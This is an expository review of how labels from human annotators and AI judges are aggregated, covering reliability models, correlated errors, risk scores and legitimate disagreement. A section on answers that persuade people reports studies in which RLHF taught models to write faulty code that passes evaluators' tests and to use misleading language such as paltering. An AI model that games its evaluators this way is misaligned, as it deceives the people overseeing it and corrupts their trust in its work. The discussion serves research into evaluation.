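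Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their Ising models, which estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, on six judges and up to 3,000 unlabelled items. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The model that lets these tendencies depend on the true label was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time on these tasks, respectively, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent.

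These gains are much larger than Kohli's conclusion suggests, although the judges and data were different. But both methods depend on shared mistakes leaving a trace in the labels, for example by affecting some judges more than others. If every judge accepts the same false claims, their labels are the same as if the claims were true. According to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), models may agree because each reasoned independently, because they saw the same test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits, and agreement alone does not show which explanation is right.

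*VoirDire* (2026) proves that paired versions of an item can show which pattern shared by the judges reflects quality, while the judges' outputs alone cannot. The method changes a superficial feature of an answer, such as its formatting, and gives less weight to score patterns that shift with it. On yes-or-no and preference tasks, this was up to 5.3 percentage points more accurate than existing methods. It needs no gold labels, but someone has to suspect that a feature biases the judges and be able to change it without changing the answer's quality. The method does not help when all the judges believe the same false claim.

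### Which verdicts to doubt

Even if a panel's verdicts cannot be corrected automatically, it is useful to know which ones people should check. Dawid–Skene's probabilities can help identify them, but correlated errors make these probabilities overconfident, as with the annotators who copy each other.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a different risk score, SCUR, which also needs no gold labels. It is based on a model that predicts each judge's preference between two answers from the other judges' preferences. The score combines three warning signs:

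1. **Uncertainty.** The average prediction is close to 50%.
2. **Mismatch.** The judges' stated probabilities are uncertain or differ from the predictions.
3. **Sensitivity.** The model expects the preferences to change if the two answers swap places or the judging instructions change.

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile z among comparable items, so that 0.9 means a stronger warning than on 90% of them. The score is

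risk = 1 − [(1 − z_1) × (1 − z_2) × (1 − z_3)]^(1/3)

In one case, four of five judges agreed on the wrong answer. The percentiles of 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833 give a risk of 0.955, so the item would go to a person for review despite the majority.

The table shows how often the majority was wrong, first for all verdicts and then for the half that each method rated most reliable. "Average probability" is a simpler method that averages the judges' probabilities for the two answers and rates a verdict as more reliable the further the average is from 50%.

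| Data set | All verdicts | Dawid–Skene | Average probability | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 34.3% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 12.2% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 9.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (following prompts) | 21.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

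SCUR beat Dawid–Skene on all five data sets, but on HaluEval almost all of the improvement came from using the judges' probabilities instead of only their votes. The last two rows are weak evidence because their trials tested only 83 and 40 items respectively. SCUR also beat the other methods on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, which is where errors are hardest to notice. But Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share a bias. On Chatbot Arena, almost one in five of the verdicts rated safest was wrong.

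### Answers that persuade people

People who evaluate answers they cannot fully check can be in the same position as AI judges. Suppose five annotators decide whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Half the answers are correct, 30% are obviously wrong, and 20% are wrong but convincing. Four annotators judge by appearance and the fifth checks the facts. Each also makes independent slips on 5% of the answers.

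The checker is right 95% of the time. The other four are right on 95% of the ordinary answers but only 5% of the convincing wrong ones, which makes 77% overall. With enough items, Dawid–Skene reverses these accuracies, estimating 95% for the four and 77% for the checker. The model fits the labels perfectly because the annotators' labels are independent once we know whether an answer *looks* right, so it estimates whether each answer looks right instead of whether it is right. When the other four accept a convincing wrong answer and the checker rejects it, the model assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the checker being mistaken.

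RLHF can make the problem worse because it rewards a chatbot for answers, correct or not, that annotators approve of. If training doubled the share of convincing wrong answers to 40% and reduced the shares of the other two kinds, the four annotators' true accuracy would fall from 77% to 59%. Their estimated accuracy would stay at 95%, so the developer would see no sign of the drop.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early experimental study of this effect, compared people's judgments with gold labels before and after ordinary RLHF training that was not meant to make the model deceptive. On a programming task, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all the tests the evaluators designed. It also wrote less readable code and made fewer of the common errors that people look for. These changes would make annotators' mistakes more alike, because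 anyone who relied on the usual tests and looked for the usual errors would accept the same faulty programs.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured misleading language directly. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more frequent, both on a benchmark about products for sale and on a benchmark of political questions. On the political questions, evasive "weasel words" rose by 9.8% and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, by about 4%. Since ratings and misleading language rose together, a higher rating does not show that the answers have become more honest.

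Asking annotators to review their own labels may not help much, because both people and AI judges may endorse a label they did not give. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose which of two texts they preferred, and some then had their choice secretly switched to the other text. They missed 91% of the switches. AI judges noticed nearly all such switches when they could still see their earlier reasoning, but missed more than half when they could not.

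Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half. The standard test measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, and scores on it hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would not notice the damage.

### What can correct a shared mistake

Gold labels are most useful on items where appearance and truth are likely to differ. In the example with the checker, only one answer in five is convincing but wrong, so 20 random gold items would include about four such answers. The checker would usually get all four right, while the others would rarely get even one right. All five annotators would do equally well on the remaining 16. An expert who picks out answers that look good but may contain errors can therefore learn much more from the same number of gold labels.

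Disagreement between judges is an easy way to find some of these items. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of them. If experts labelled all 681, they would correct 90% of the panel's errors. They would miss the other 29, on which the judges were unanimous. To estimate how many unanimous verdicts are wrong, a project also has to check a random sample of them. A sample of 50 would include at least one error 99% of the time.

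The gold labels need checking too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all disagreed with the answer key on 6 of 46 science questions, and on at least one of these all four chose the same answer. They may have shared a mistake, or the key may have been wrong.

Adding annotators with different information can expose a shared mistake before anyone collects gold labels. If only one annotator checks the facts, Dawid–Skene can treat all of that person's objections as individual errors. If a second annotator also checks, both would object to 26% of the answers that look right, whereas two people making independent errors at the same rates would both object to only 9%. The excess means that the checkers either noticed something the others missed or share a mistake of their own, and a few gold labels on those answers would show which. Adding more people who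 judge by appearance would only make the model more confident in the wrong answers.

The same applies to time and tools. Giving annotators longer to read a program helps little if they run the same tests it was written to pass. New tests, written by someone who has not seen the program or the earlier tests, can reveal errors that the first set missed. For factual answers, an annotator could check the original sources instead of relying on the chatbot's summary. These checks cost more per label, but they can make one annotator's errors less dependent on everyone else's. If the average correlation between Kohli's nine judges were halved, they would provide 3.5 effective votes instead of 2.2. Adding judges at the original correlation could not raise the total to 3.5, however many were added.

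## When disagreement is not error

Dawid–Skene, GLAD, Raykar's model and Welinder's model all assume that each item has one true label, so they treat any other answer as a mistake. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts this assumption for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. But Plank argues that a question such as whether a comment is toxic can have several reasonable answers, and that choosing one discards information.

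### Seven against three

Suppose ten annotators judge whether posts are offensive. Seven share one outlook and three share another, and the two outlooks lead to different answers on 20% of the posts. Every annotator labels every post and applies their outlook without mistakes, and the two classes are equally common.

The one-accuracy version of Dawid–Skene starts from the vote shares, so on each disputed post it gives the seven's answer a probability of 70%. The first M-step then estimates an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94% for each of the seven and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86% for each of the three. In the next E-step, the odds in favour of the seven's answer on a disputed post are

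(0.94/0.06)⁷ / (0.86/0.14)³

or about a million to one. The following M-step scores the seven at 100% and the three at 80%. The model's answers are the majority's on every post, and it is practically certain of them.

Recruiting different people would change these scores, but labelling more posts would not. With three annotators of the first outlook and seven of the second, the scores and the disputed answers would reverse without anyone changing their mind. If the project kept only annotators who scored above 85%, it would dismiss all three members of the minority, and its later data would contain no disagreement.

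The three annotators in the minority can have even less influence than under majority vote. If three of the ten annotators are chosen at random to label each post, the minority supplies at least two of the labels 18% of the time, and majority vote then returns the minority's answer. A model that had already learned the scores above would give one annotator from the majority more weight than two from the minority combined. The minority's answer would win only if all three labels came from the minority, which happens less than 1% of the time.

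### Telling a minority view from incompetence

The labels rule out independent carelessness. If the three annotators each made independent errors on 20% of the posts, they would all be wrong together on only 0.8% of them. Instead, they always depart from the majority together, which Welinder's model could represent as a group with its own decision boundary. But three people who had misread the instructions in the same way would produce the same labels, so the labels alone cannot distinguish a minority view from a shared misunderstanding.

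One source of evidence is asking the same person the same question again. Someone who is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes at random gives the same answer twice on 68% of yes-or-no items (0.8² + 0.2²), while each of the three would repeat their answer on almost all items. Repeating questions can therefore reveal carelessness, but not a consistent misunderstanding, because someone who misunderstands the task in the same way each time also repeats their answers.

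Items with checkable answers test whether someone reads carefully and understands the task. A person who is right 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of getting 20 out of 20. Someone who gets them all right may still lack the knowledge that the disputed items require, so it also helps to ask annotators for their reasons.

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense. They reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

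The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. In one case, a text said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and a second sentence said it could cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction and later rejected their own reasoning, although two colleagues accepted it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it upheld their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. They also report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items, which must include cases where another annotator who gave the same label upheld their explanation. Removing the 129 errors reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. Some annotators may have changed their minds because they had read their colleagues' explanations, so their original labels were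 not necessarily slips.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether the annotators shared one truth. They allow each annotator a personal truth, which on a hidden scale is

annotator j's truth for item i = shared truth + j's stable deviation on that item

Their test looks at who accepted whose explanations:

log odds that k accepts j's explanation of item i = constant + effect of j + effect of k + effect of i + effect of the pair (j, k)

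If there is one truth and some items are hard, the item effects should vary most. If the truth differs between people, certain pairs of annotators should accept each other's reasoning more often than expected from their general habits. The estimated standard deviations were 1.08 for the person judging, 0.97 for the item, 0.48 for the pair and 0.13 for the author of the explanation.

Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better, but the evidence is mixed. Items varied twice as much as pairs, and the large effect of the person judging may only mean that some people are stricter than others. The study had only four annotators, and in four of the sixteen pairs a person judged their own work. Chew and colleagues also warn that a pair effect does not prove that both views are legitimate, because the same pattern would appear if experts agreed with experts and novices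 with novices.

### Stable differences between people

Plank's position paper introduces the term *human label variation* for differences between plausible answers, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. It cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its sentence pairs. Plank mainly proposes that researchers publish every annotator's labels, with information about the annotators, instead of one combined label per item. Plank calls separating errors from real variation an open challenge.

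Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected data of this kind in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age group and ethnicity. Each participant judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Most annotation projects have three to five labels per conversation, too few to compare groups.

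Some groups of raters agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of agreement, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. A difference in how much groups agree internally does not show that they hold different views of safety.

For preference comparisons, the best evidence on what people disagree about comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two data sets on which Huang and colleagues later tested RGPO. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found opposing preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

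| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste or of how people read the request. RGPO drops almost a third of the HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, and people may firmly disagree on some of them. However, Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators. The table also does not show whether the same people prefer short answers every time, as they would if the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators.

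### Preferences formed on the spot

People may also answer without having had a preference beforehand. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research for this idea. In 1964, Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", which means the same thing.

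As the introduction mentioned, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs. Across all annotators, only 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The 20% figure better describes the data as a whole, because the median gives an annotator with two similar pairs as much weight as one with twenty.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the annotator had rated an identical answer to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning the annotator had no preference to report, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which depend on what the annotator considers at the time. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real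 but unsettled view.

The researchers observed the differences in scores, but the classification is their interpretation. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. A person may also use a 100-point scale differently on different days and still prefer the same one of two answers.

The second data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

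Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of annotators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. Part of the link may come from the scale's upper limit, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The comparison doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and the effect of such filtering on reward models is untested.

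Ghafouri and colleagues propose that projects repeat some items, reword others and swap the order of answers. Projects would then exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and treat constructed preferences with caution. If ratings reflected confusion about the task, they would fix the task or screen the annotators. Genuine preferences, including disagreements, would serve as the training signal. These checks cannot detect when annotators consistently interpret a question in different ways, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

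A reliability model would treat the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 as a noisy observer of its true quality. If the person had no preference, there is no true value for the scores to vary around, and a better estimate of the person's reliability would not reveal a preference.

### The annotator's state

An annotator's judgment may also shift with their condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who work under sustained stress or read distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. The paper is more about strain than ordinary tiredness, but fatigue could affect the labels in the same way.

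If a share f of the labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, then

observed preference = usual preference + f × δ

With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift, because the shift is always in the same direction. A reward model that fits the 53% exactly would score the favoured kind of answer 0.12 higher. RLHF can amplify this gap. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

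Labels from annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together. By the formula behind Kohli's effective votes, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. Because they would agree with one another, a reliability model would not rate any of them as less reliable.

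All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The most direct test is to check whether people increasingly prefer comforting answers as they read more distressing material, which would require developers' private records of who labelled what and when. Chew and colleagues did find some variation between their two rounds of labelling, but the task had changed in between, so the variation does not measure fatigue or stress.

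### Keeping more than one answer

The simplest alternative to a single label is to keep the distribution of answers, such as 70% "offensive" and 30% "not offensive", and train a model to predict it. The distribution shows that people disagreed but not why. Ten people who each answer "offensive" 70% of the time produce the same average as seven who always do and three who never do. The distribution also includes careless answers. Plank notes that most papers on learning from such labels still test their models against a single correct answer, so a model gets no credit for predicting the split.

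Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training used every individual label. They proposed an alternative model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. Its AUC for telling divided pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

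Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, predict each annotator's label separately. Their network has shared layers that process the text and a small output layer for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. The majority vote of the 18 predictions had an F1 of 59.5, against 57.3 for a network trained on majority labels, and training took only 9% longer. Training a separate network for each person gave 53.5, because many annotators had too few labels.

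The method had mixed results in recognising six emotions in Reddit posts. With all 82 annotators, it did better than majority labels on two emotions and worse on four. With only the 53 annotators who had given more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four and worse on two, and the ranges of the results mostly overlapped. The benefit was clearer in the spread of its predictions, which matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

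Modelling groups of annotators requires fewer labels per person than modelling each annotator separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree and trains one model per cluster. This worked better than both majority vote and one model per annotator. As with the groups in Welinder's duck experiment, the clusters do not show which group is right.

### Choosing whose views count

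A content filter has to remove a post or leave it up, even if it can predict what each annotator would say. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who runs the system decide whose predicted views settle the matter:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in the data would rate any comment.
2. Allocate the twelve seats of a jury by characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and political affiliation.
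3. Draw 100 juries of matching annotators at random and average the twelve predicted ratings in each.
4. Use the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

If the seven annotators and the three in the earlier example belonged to two known groups, giving the minority's group seven of the twelve seats would reverse every disputed answer without changing the data or the predictions.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The proportion of non-white members in the juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual. Choosing different people does not account for all of these changes, because the jury model also predicts ratings more accurately than the standard classifier and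 would have changed some verdicts even with the original mix of annotators. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose a prejudiced jury, and recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that others can object.

Reward models could also differ between groups or individuals. Liu and colleagues describe the standard reward as a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the request and the answer, with the same weights for everyone. A group model would give each group its own weights, so length, for instance, could raise the score for one group and lower it for another. The choice consistency c_j cannot represent such differences, because it multiplies all of a person's score gaps by the same number. The three would be modelled as less consistent, even though they agree firmly with the majority on most items and disagree firmly on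 the rest.

Fitting separate weights for each person would require far too much data. A typical model with 7 billion parameters computes 4,096 features to be weighted, while the average MultiPref annotator made 184 comparisons. Personal reward models therefore have to share most of what they learn across people. They also rely on the assumption that each person has stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this assumption usually goes unchecked.

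### The case for reliability models

Defenders of reliability models can reply that some annotators are careless. Aroyo and colleagues set out to preserve diverse opinions, yet removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work. Some finished suspiciously fast, and others gave every conversation the same label. But these criteria depend on how people worked, not on whether they agreed with the majority. A low reliability score alone would not have distinguished these raters from careful people with unusual views.

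Many questions have a correct answer. In the PRISM example from the introduction, an annotator may prefer the answer that names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president because it is brief, but that answer is still wrong. A developer can ask annotators about accuracy and style separately and apply a reliability model only to the accuracy labels.

On many tasks, the choice of method hardly matters. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compared ways of ranking AI systems from people's judgments and found that all the methods gave similar rankings where annotators mostly agreed. In simulations with known true labels, Dawid–Skene recovered those labels more accurately than the study's own method. However, the study's method produced steadier rankings when the set of annotators changed, which is useful when opinions are divided.

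The strongest argument for a single estimate is that a single system must still act. Keeping every opinion postpones the decision, and someone must still set a rule, such as whether to remove a post that 30% of people find offensive. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that a reliability model could combine their separate predictions at the end. That would bring back the original problem if the low scores belonged to a minority with a different outlook. Every method in the table gives some people's judgment more influence than others':

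| Method | Answer on the posts that divide the seven and the three | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | the seven's | the largest group among those who labelled the item |
| Reliability model | the seven's, with near certainty | people who agree with the estimated consensus |
| Filtering by consistency | the seven's, since nobody is inconsistent | people with settled views |
| Distribution of labels | 70% to 30% | everyone recruited, until someone sets a threshold |
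| One prediction per annotator | ten separate answers | whoever the final rule favours |
| Jury | depends on the seats | the people chosen by whoever allocates the seats |
| Group reward models | one answer for each group | each group for its own members, once a developer has defined the groups |

About a fifth of the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues classified involved an unclear request, and the chatbot could have asked what the user meant. But they found that AI judges tend to favour one response even when people are divided, and can give a chatbot a lower score for asking. A developer who selects models by these scores may therefore train them to guess what the user wants.
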